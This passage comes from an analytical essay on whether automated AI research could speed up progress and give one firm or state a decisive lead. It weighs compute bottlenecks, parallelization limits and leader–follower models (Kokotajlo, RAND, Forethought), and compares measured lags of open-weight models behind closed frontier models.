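- If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by the weight of researchers must exceed β. With equal weights, r must be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because it would mean human researchers could produce an explosion without any automation. But an elasticity below 1 could still allow a large temporary speed-up. At 0.83, research could become up to 32 times as fast before reaching the ceiling.

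To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. A company that can't replace researchers with compute would hardly change its mix.

The baseline version measures research compute without adjustment. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies used far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so researchers and compute look like good substitutes.

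The other version counts full-size experiments. If a company gets ten times as much research compute while its largest training run also grows tenfold, it can run ten times as many tests of a given size, but no more tests at the size of its newest model. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers couldn't replace experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

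The answer therefore depends on whether experiments must grow with frontier training runs. If they must, better software doesn't help, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion and leaves the number of full-size experiments unchanged.

Both estimates are weak measurements because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because the number of full-size experiments is research compute divided by training compute and therefore never changes in their data. They concede that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

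The baseline estimate is also less secure than its standard error suggests. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. A value below 1 implies a ceiling, which at 0.89 is roughly 300 times the starting pace with equal weights, though they describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar.

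Whitfill and Wu offer one argument against the baseline. If the baseline were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, yet it does. But they calculated research compute from training compute, so the baseline could fail this test even if it were right. Better data would help more than further analysis of these figures. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

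### Whether small experiments are enough

A company can avoid much of the bottleneck if small experiments predict full-size results. If results from runs a thousandth of the size carry over, it can try 1,000 ideas for the compute of one full-size run. Researchers already make some such predictions from very small models, according to Chan and colleagues. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments only raises the level of progress. For progress to keep accelerating, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

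Forethought argues from history that small experiments are enough. Over the decade before 2025, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and it apparently didn't. This counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck, unless companies were so short of researchers that having fewer experiments did little harm. The argument doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears only once researchers are plentiful.

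Small experiments can also mislead. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, gives large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. A laboratory that judged it only by small tests might have dropped it. The transformer may not be unusual in this respect, since changes whose benefits depend on scale accounted for most of the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

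The problem should be milder if the explosion happens on a fixed stock of chips, because the largest run can't keep using more raw compute. A test on 1% of the company's chips would remain 1% of the size of the largest run, whereas in the past a test of a given size shrank relative to the largest run every year. The test could still miss effects that appear only in more capable models.

Some routes to better AI may need few large experiments. Forethought's examples include building better tools around a finished model, designing experiments more carefully and stopping unpromising experiments early. It argues that an intelligence explosion needs only one route that compute doesn't block. But a single route could keep progress accelerating only if it didn't run out of improvements.

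People in the industry seem to feel short of compute. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". Suppose that is right, and that ten times the compute and ten times the researchers together would make progress ten times as fast. Then ten times the researchers alone would only double the pace. But this is one person's guess about adding chips, and adding researchers who are better than any human might have a different effect.

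### Waiting for results

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for its experiments. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, each depending on the results of the last. If human researchers take three weeks to plan each round and the computers take one week to run it, the project lasts 40 weeks. If automated researchers plan instantly, it lasts ten weeks. Adding more of them shortens it further only if they find a way to use fewer rounds.

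Training runs are the most significant delay of this kind that Chan and colleagues identify, since they can take three months or more. If each doubling in the earlier example with r = 1.5 required a new three-month run, progress would stop accelerating at the fourth doubling. From then on, software would improve sixteenfold a year, compared with about sixfold at the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use for recent progress.

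Developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly, with further training and better tools, instead of starting a new run. They can also make new runs shorter. If training efficiency doubles, a company can reach the old level of capability in six weeks instead of three months, but it gives up the better model that the full three months would have produced. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how far these workarounds can go, and that direct evidence on time limits is lacking. Some gains from automated research have so far been small. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%.

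### How many researchers can work at once

The standard growth equation accounts for researchers duplicating some of each other's work, but it still implies that enough of them could make progress arbitrarily fast. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

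Trammell proposes that research is limited by either the researchers and their equipment or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at the same time, whichever is scarcer. This technology includes anything that helps divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples include Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents and a simulator accurate enough to test many changes to a factory at once.

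Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in the number who can usefully work together. But copies of one model also tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr, who disagreed, may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than 100 copies of Einstein would have.

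What happens after the jump depends on how quickly the technology for working in parallel improves. If it keeps up with the growing workforce, the standard models hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology in general, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

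In Trammell's model, estimates of r above 1 therefore no longer show that an explosion would occur on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 would still rule one out. Historical data may reveal little about the missing quantity, because Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held progress back more than difficulty in coordinating them.

Trammell suggests directly testing how well AI agents can do research in parallel. Researchers could give ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measure how much they achieve in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would suggest how quickly that limit can rise. This would separate the difficulty of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which are mixed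 together in past data.

### Why new chips would arrive too late

Automated researchers could also design better chips, but manufacturing and construction would still take years, as Chan and colleagues point out. Even an immediate jump in production would do little at first, because new chips add to a large existing stock. If a company's stock of chips normally doubles every year, it grows by about 19% in three months. If AI doubled the output of every factory overnight, the stock would grow by about 40% instead. Software improving ten times as fast as it has recently would become about 100 times as efficient in the same three months.

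Over a few months, a company can get more research compute mainly by taking chips from other uses. According to Inference Magazine, most of the compute that cloud providers were buying would serve customers, and little would go to researchers' experiments. A leader that stopped serving customers could quickly multiply its experiments, but it would lose revenue, and outsiders might notice. It could do this only once, and rivals could do the same.

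### A rival with three times the chips

Suppose one company has full automation, and a rival has three times as many chips but makes no efficiency gains of its own. At Tadepalli's baseline rate of 0.92 log points a year, the leader's software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. To offset the rival's chips, its efficiency has to triple, which takes:

ln 3 ÷ 0.92 = 1.10 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 1.2 years of progress at today's pace

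Tadepalli's range for the rate implies a time of about half a year to 2.6 years. If automation made progress ten times as fast, the central figure would fall to about six weeks.

A real rival would also make progress. If the rival continued at today's pace while the leader went ten times as fast, the leader would need about seven weeks. If the leader went only twice as fast, it would need the full 1.2 years.

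Tripling its software's efficiency lets the leader run only as many AI researchers as the rival's chips could run with the old software, and it still can't run as many full-size experiments. Suppose the leader splits its compute by Whitfill and Wu's ratio, with one unit for experiments and three for training, while the rival has 12 units. If the rival also uses three for training, it has nine left for experiments, nine times as many as the leader.

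A compute bottleneck can protect a rival with extra chips, but only if the bottleneck is severe, meaning that the elasticity is low. A rival with only human researchers, but three times as many researchers and chips as the leader had before automation, does three times as much research as the leader used to do, whatever the elasticity. If chips and researchers have equal weights, an elasticity of about 0.61 limits the leader to that same level, even with unlimited automated researchers. Below that elasticity, the rival does more research. At 0.83, a leader with a thousand times its former workforce does more than three times as much research as the rival. Smarter researchers would improve the leader's position further.

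If the leader has most of the chips, the same bottleneck slows its rivals more. Suppose that chips alone set the pace of research and that a follower has a third as many as the leader. Stealing the leader's automated researchers wouldn't help the follower much, because it would still lack the chips to test their ideas. Unless it could also copy the leader's later discoveries, it would need three years to do the research that the leader does in one. After one year, the follower would need two more years to reach the point the leader had already reached, and after two years it would need four more. This gap would grow even if progress didn't accelerate, and the follower couldn't quickly correct the imbalance in chips by building more factories. It would need to copy the leader's discoveries or combine its chips with those of other companies.

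Time limits tend to preserve a lead without lengthening it. If a new model takes three months to train regardless of who trains it, a follower six months behind can stay six months behind, provided it has enough chips and knows what to train. Limits on coordination could favor the leader more, because the leader can keep its methods secret. Two companies with the same chips and equally good models could progress at very different speeds if only one of them knew how to make a million AI researchers work together.

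## Models of competition between a leader and a follower

If automated research accelerates and neither limited compute nor limited time stops it, how far ahead the leader gets depends on what its rivals do. In the simplest case, a follower does exactly what the leader did, a few months later.

### A follower four months behind

In this example, the leader's pace of progress rises tenfold over 18 months, growing by the same percentage each month. Chan and colleagues' central values imply an acceleration of about this size. The follower has the same chips and methods, and speeds up in the same way four months later. The table shows the gap between them in months of progress at today's pace, and also in software efficiency, based on the 4.5-month doubling time used earlier.

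| Month | Leader's pace (today = 1) | Gap in months of progress | Leader's software efficiency relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.9 times |
| 6 | 2.2 | 7 | 2.8 times |
| 12 | 4.6 | 15 | 9 times |
| 18 | 10 | 31 | 124 times |

The gap at month 18 is whatever the leader achieved in the previous four months, during which its pace rose from about six to ten times today's:

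gap = (18 ÷ ln 10) × (10 − 10^(14/18)) ≈ 31 months

The follower is still only four months behind, and will reach the leader's present level in month 22.

If the leader's pace fell back to today's at month 18, the gap would close faster than it had opened. By month 22 the follower would have made up the 31 months of progress while the leader added four, so the gap would be four months again. If the leader instead stayed at ten times today's pace, the gap would level off at 40 months.

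The calendar lead grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to pass through each level of capability. If the follower needed two months for each month of the leader's progress, perhaps because it had fewer chips, it would reach the leader's month-18 level of capability 22 months late, up from an initial delay of four months. If it needed only half a month, because it could copy what had already worked, it would catch up in month eight. Acceleration is enough to widen a capability lead, but lengthening the calendar lead requires a lasting difference between the two actors.

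### Whether one project can pull away

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how AI capability would rise, first on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and then in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local" rise, in which one AI would improve itself within weeks or hours until it was far more intelligent than anything around it. Hanson expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view as various people improving various technologies over decades or centuries, with each invention helping others to make the next.

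For the threshold claim, it matters most whether progress is local, meaning concentrated in one project. A project can pull away more easily if progress comes from a few big insights that it can keep to itself, and if other AI systems can't readily use what its system has learned. Many small improvements spread across many groups would favour Hanson's view.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, concludes that Hanson's predictions probably did a little better. Its main evidence is that modern AI took off when researchers applied old methods with far more compute, and that developers can reuse or even merge parts of trained networks. One reader thought developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, which would favour Yudkowsky. Others disagreed about whether GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes or mainly through more compute. If people who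 know the field can't agree on which prediction came true, the predictions were probably too vague to test. Humans also did much of the research in those years, so we can't tell from the record what would happen once they no longer did.

In a 2019 essay published by AI Impacts, Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a sudden jump, and put the chance of this at 30% or more. In the essay's toy model, each project makes discoveries and chooses whether to publish or hoard them. Everyone can use the published discoveries, but only the leader can use its own hoard. The project with the biggest hoard therefore has the most to build on and pulls further ahead of the second-best project, even though the rest of the world discovers more in total.

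This depends on the leader keeping its technology to itself. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research would, and noted that the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, despite having spies in the Manhattan Project. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but Kokotajlo answered that an entire economy leaks more than an AI project does.

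*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains the "big mistake" that Kokotajlo later admitted, which was that the essay had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, the follower is a year behind. Suppose research everywhere then speeds up tenfold. The leader gains 1,000 ideas a year, of which 900 are public, and the follower gains the same 900 plus 80 of its own. A year later the leader is 120 ideas ahead, but the follower can now gain that many in about six weeks.

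A speed-up that everyone shares therefore shortens leads measured in calendar time. I think this weakens the 2019 essay more than it weakens the threshold claim, because a company that alone had fully automated AI research would produce most of its own progress while public research continued at a human pace. Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage, but gave no calculation for that figure.

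It is uncertain whether such a company could keep its discoveries secret. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. One online commenter on the essay expected leaks to fall sharply once AI did the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team.

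### RAND's two-bloc model

In February 2026, RAND published a fuller model of competition by the economist Tobias Sytsma. It describes a leading and a following economy that both use AI able to do any work a human can. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI technology (T), how widely they have deployed it (D) and the hardware they have to run it (H). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has about 100 times as much.

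dT/dt = φ + λ₁T + β × min(D, H)

dD/dt = ξ + ρT + λ₂D − τ × max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = ψ + μY + λ₃H

The λs and β here have nothing to do with those in the growth models. The symbols mean the following:

- φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades.
- λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ describe how each gap affects its own growth. A negative value means that the follower catches up, and −0.14 halves a gap in about five years. A positive λ₁ means that better AI speeds up further AI progress, so the technology gap feeds itself.
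- β measures how much the leader learns from running its AI at scale, and ρ measures how much better technology encourages wider deployment.
- τ holds deployment back when there isn't enough hardware.
- μ measures how strongly the income gap, Y, feeds investment in hardware.

If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap is T + D. If investment responds slowly, only 70% of that gap appears at once, and the rest follows as the leader builds up capital.

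Once the head start has faded, the gaps close only if the forces that shrink them outweigh the feedback between them. With plentiful hardware, RAND derives two conditions, and both must hold:

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0

λ₁ × λ₂ > β × ρ

The second condition compares catching up, on the left, with a loop on the right in which deployment improves the technology and better technology spreads further. RAND always makes λ₂ negative, so any positive λ₁ makes the left side negative and produces a runaway gap.

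When hardware is scarce, the second condition becomes λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ) > β × μ, and λ₁ + λ₃ + μ must be negative. The leader can then run away by spending its extra income on hardware. RAND calls this a hardware moat because the shortage slows the leader at first but later protects it.

RAND illustrates the model with stylised scenarios that all start from the same six-month head start:

| Scenario | λ₁ | λ₁ × λ₂ | β × ρ | Outcome over 20 years |
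|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.063 | 0.005 | Gap closes quickly |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.023 | 0.08 | Gap persists but stays limited |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.81 | Runaway gap |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.01 | Runaway gap |

In the "stable gap" scenario, the gap would run away if hardware were plentiful, because the feedback (0.08) would exceed catching up (0.023). Scarce hardware prevents this by reducing the feedback to 0.01, below the 0.015 for catching up. The flywheel scenario reaches an income gap comparable to that of the intelligence explosion, even though rivals copy the leader's technology fairly quickly.

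### What the simulations found

RAND ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run, with input values drawn at random from wide ranges. It counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

| Head start | Investment response | Gap closes | Gap grows but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
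|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but hardly affects how often the gap closes, because in the equations the head start sets the initial gap and the other values determine whether it grows. Many of the growing gaps are small. In runs where the gap grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

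Of the runs that reached 100-fold, 96% had a positive λ₁. RAND reports that these runs took a median of about 10 years to reach it, with the fastest taking about three. The rest took a median of about 14.5 years.

The shares depend on the range RAND chose for λ₁, so they can't be read as probabilities. RAND drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the runs had a positive λ₁, which assumes that AI progress feeds itself, and all of those had to diverge. Had the range been −0.50 to 0.30, only about 38% would have diverged for that reason. The simulations are more informative about how the two groups differ. By the same arithmetic, nearly four in five of the runs with a positive λ₁ reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about one in 18 of the others.

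### A leader that alone has automated AI research

RAND takes the upper end of the range for λ₁ from a calculation about the very case that the threshold claim describes, in which only the leader has automated AI research. The calculation starts from Eth and Davidson's figures for software progress:

1. Software efficiency doubles about every six months, which is a growth rate of ln 2 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.4 a year.
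2. Automation makes progress four times as fast, so the leader gains three times the base rate on top of what it had.
3. Half of software progress matters for the overall quality of AI technology.
4. A quarter of the extra progress stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can.

λ₁ = 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

RAND rounds this down to 0.5. At 0.53, without the other feedbacks, a twofold technology lead would grow to 100-fold in about three and a half years.

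The result depends on the assumption that a quarter of the gain persists. If half persisted, λ₁ would be 1.05, and if a twentieth persisted, it would be about 0.1. RAND supports the other share, the half in step 3, with estimates that better algorithms account for roughly 40 to 60% of frontier AI improvements. It gives no evidence for the quarter, even though the main dispute is whether the gains stay with the leader. The formula also can't produce a negative λ₁. If even 1% of the gain persisted, λ₁ would be positive and the model would produce a runaway gap.

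The number also seems to be in the wrong term of the equation. The formula calculates the difference between two growth rates. On the logarithmic scale, the leader's technology grows by 0.53 a year more than the follower's. A fixed difference adds the same amount to the gap every year, so it should be a constant term, like φ. RAND instead uses it as λ₁, which multiplies the gap. Both quantities are "per year", so they are easy to confuse, but they lead to very different results. The table starts from a twofold lead and leaves out all the other feedbacks.

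| Years | Leader's technology relative to the follower's, with a fixed difference in growth | With growth proportional to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 5.7 times | 7.3 times |
| 5 | 28 times | 14,000 times |
| 10 | 380 times | 10^57 times |

No technology could be 10^57 times as good as another, so the proportional version can only be accurate for a few years. RAND acknowledges that its equations are a first approximation. It also acknowledges that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, the gap would stop growing at some very large size.

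With a fixed difference, diffusion can stop the gap from growing, and the speed of copying determines whether sole possession produces an overwhelming lead or a moderate one. Without the persistent share, and with rivals' copying treated separately, the leader's advantage is 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or 2.1 a year, and the gap settles where copying removes as much as the leader adds. If rivals close the gap at 15% a year, it settles at 2.1 ÷ 0.15 = 14, which is more than a millionfold. If they close half of it every six months, it settles at about 1.5, or 4.5-fold.

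Growth proportional to the gap would be right for two fully automated actors with returns to research effort above 1, because better software would make the leader improve faster than the follower. With Chan and colleagues' central values, and today's pace as the starting point, the coefficient for a small gap would be about 0.39 × 1.4, or 0.55. This is close to RAND's figure only by coincidence, since RAND's formula doesn't include the returns to research effort. If those returns were below 1, the coefficient would be negative, and the ratio between the two actors' software levels would shrink even if nobody copied anything. We can't determine which case applies just from knowing that automation makes research four times as fast.

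Even where RAND's equation fits, the follower may not be falling further behind in time. Two actors governed by the same growth equation follow the same path, as in the example of the follower four months behind the leader. In that example the logarithmic gap grew almost eightfold in 18 months, which corresponds to an average λ₁ of about 1.4, nearly three times the highest value RAND used. This would count as a runaway lead under the model, even though the follower reaches every level exactly four months after the leader. RAND's definition also requires that the follower can't restore the balance, but the simulations test only the ratio.

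### Acting early or late

RAND also simulated policies that a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware, for instance through controls on advanced chips. "Ecosystem containment" is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through standards and procurement rules. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20, among runs that would otherwise have reached one.

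| Policy | Prevented with a positive λ₁ | Prevented in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Where strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in runs with a positive λ₁ and 6.9 years in the others. In runs with a positive λ₁, strong denial succeeded about 25% of the time if it began early, and its success rate fell quickly as the gap widened.

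RAND concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its strength, but the other runs support this less clearly. At a fivefold gap, going from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate, and strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points. The percentages are also rough, because there were only about 80 of these runs.

The poor results against an intelligence explosion may largely reflect how weak RAND assumed the policies to be. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06. RAND drew the positive values evenly from 0 to 0.5, so that would turn about 12% of them negative, almost exactly the share of runs in which the policy worked. (The match is only rough evidence, since runs that reached a 100-fold gap probably had higher values than average.) A real embargo that cut the leader off from most new chips might lower λ₁ by much more, or by less if the leader could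 keep improving its software on the chips it already had. We can't tell which from RAND's figures.

### Dominance without an intelligence explosion

RAND describes an intelligence explosion as sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage. It is sufficient in the model almost by definition, because a positive λ₁ always makes the gap between the leader and the follower grow. But about a fifth of the runs with a positive λ₁ didn't reach a 100-fold gap within 20 years.

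The claim that sole possession of fully automated AI research isn't necessary for runaway dominance rests on 82 of the 4,000 runs. In 80 of them, the leader spent its extra income on hardware, ran more AI, learned from running it and earned still more. Learning from deployment was enough without this reinvestment in only two runs, because growing deployment usually runs into a shortage of hardware.

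These 82 runs probably understate how much reinvestment contributes. RAND attributed every run with a positive λ₁ to an intelligence explosion, even if hardware spending or deployment did much to widen the gap. But reinvestment alone makes the gap run away only under demanding conditions. If rivals close 15% of the technology gap and 20% of the hardware gap each year, μ must be above about 0.026, even with the strongest learning from deployment that RAND allows (β = 1). RAND's range for μ runs from 0.003, based on global cloud spending in 2025, to 0.1, which represents wartime mobilisation. A μ of 0.026 means putting about 2.6% of national income into AI infrastructure each year, and with half as much learning the threshold rises to about 4.6%. A determined state could afford that spending, but it is unknown whether learning from deployment is anywhere near that strong, and RAND says its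 range for β has no empirical precedent.

The routes without an intelligence explosion also assume very advanced AI. In RAND's main model, AI can replace human workers in every task, which would include AI research. Both economies would therefore already have something close to full automation, and neither would have sole possession of it. RAND shows that dominance remains possible if AI replaces people less completely, but it didn't repeat the simulations for that case. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that dominance could emerge after both sides have full automation than that it could emerge before either does.

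Forethought describes another economic route. Once AI can do all cognitive and physical work, output could buy more labour, which would produce more output, and growth itself could speed up. (Forethought notes that most economists don't expect such an acceleration.) It illustrates this with an equation in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

If two countries start at sizes 2 and 1, with k = 0.01 per year, their sizes are 4 and 1.3 after 25 years, 10 and 1.7 after 40 years, and 100 and 2 after 49 years. The larger country goes from twice to about 50 times the size of the smaller one. It stays 50 years ahead throughout, so the smaller country is another delayed follower, with a delay long enough to matter a great deal.

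Trade weakens this result, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks that the United States could plausibly reach that share through a lead in AI, and that the United States and its allies together already have it. Cutting off trade would slow growth at first, since no country can make everything it needs, but a few weeks of this might seem acceptable if the economy later doubled within months.

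Forethought sees diffusion as a more serious obstacle. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping to run them. A German manufacturer might use an American AI to learn how to build advanced robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. To outgrow the rest of the world, the US government would have to forbid many such sales, which would cost American companies revenue and might let Chinese companies take the business. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow everyone else, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

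These routes are a reason to watch for other thresholds besides sole possession of automated research. A state could build a lasting lead through hardware and trade policy even if its rivals had equally good research systems. But a rival would have more ways to interfere, since data centres and export bans are harder to hide than better software.

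## How fast rivals have caught up so far

RAND had to assume how quickly followers catch up, but past AI releases provide some measurements. Most compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Open models are a reasonable stand-in for followers because many of the best come from Chinese companies with much less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

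### Measured lags

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with its October 2025 estimate of three months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

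These averages are less precise than they look. The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement. The average lag in months and the average gap in points needn't match, since scores jump when new models are released, but they give quite different impressions of how far behind the followers are.

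The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model from April 2026. It used nine benchmarks across five fields, two of them with questions that aren't public, and estimated each model's ability from which questions it answered correctly. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. The benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose suggested a lag of about two months.

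*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber capabilities. It reports a lag of 4 to 7 months for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for models from most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older, and V4 Pro matched one that was five months older. The models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for cyber tasks even when it came out. V4 Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than the reported 4 to 7 months.

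Newer findings in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* include an October 2026 estimate that the best open model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind. A September test of reasoning about furniture assembly found a lag of about seven months. The widest comparison, *How far behind are open models*, used about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks and found a longer lag on tests with private questions.

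| Measured by | Followers | Area | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open models | Overall | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models | Overall | 4 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models | Overall | 7 (4–14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | 8 |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open models | Visual reasoning | 7 |
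| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open models | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open models | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public tests. Open models may lag even further behind in real work, because developers also train on the kinds of task that make good tests. But private tests may make the lag look longer than it is, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of those companies run open models badly.

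The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, and how close it seems to the leading American models depends heavily on the test. It placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a popular ranking of text models, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest leading models at cyber tasks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) gave K3 a higher combined score than Claude Fable 5 but still preferred Fable for their daily work.

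Even for a single pair of companies, the lag depends on what counts as catching up. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 beat several of o1-preview's benchmark scores 4.3 months later. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long it took an open model to match o1-preview's average over a set of tests, and found a lag of 8.5 months.

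It isn't clear whether followers are catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time to catch up halves with each era of AI. In the current era, which they date from late 2025, open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. Only the first is close to half the earlier 8.5 months. *How far behind are open models* finds instead that the gap has grown since R1 came out in January 2025.

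All these measurements count how long a follower took to reach a given level, so they leave out levels that no follower has reached yet. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in capability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another combined index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but by then Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. On CAISI's scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro, a model from the same month. GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

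### Seven weeks at the top

Among the leading American companies, the race is closer. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then to June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports. The longest lead in that period, held by o1, lasted just over three months.

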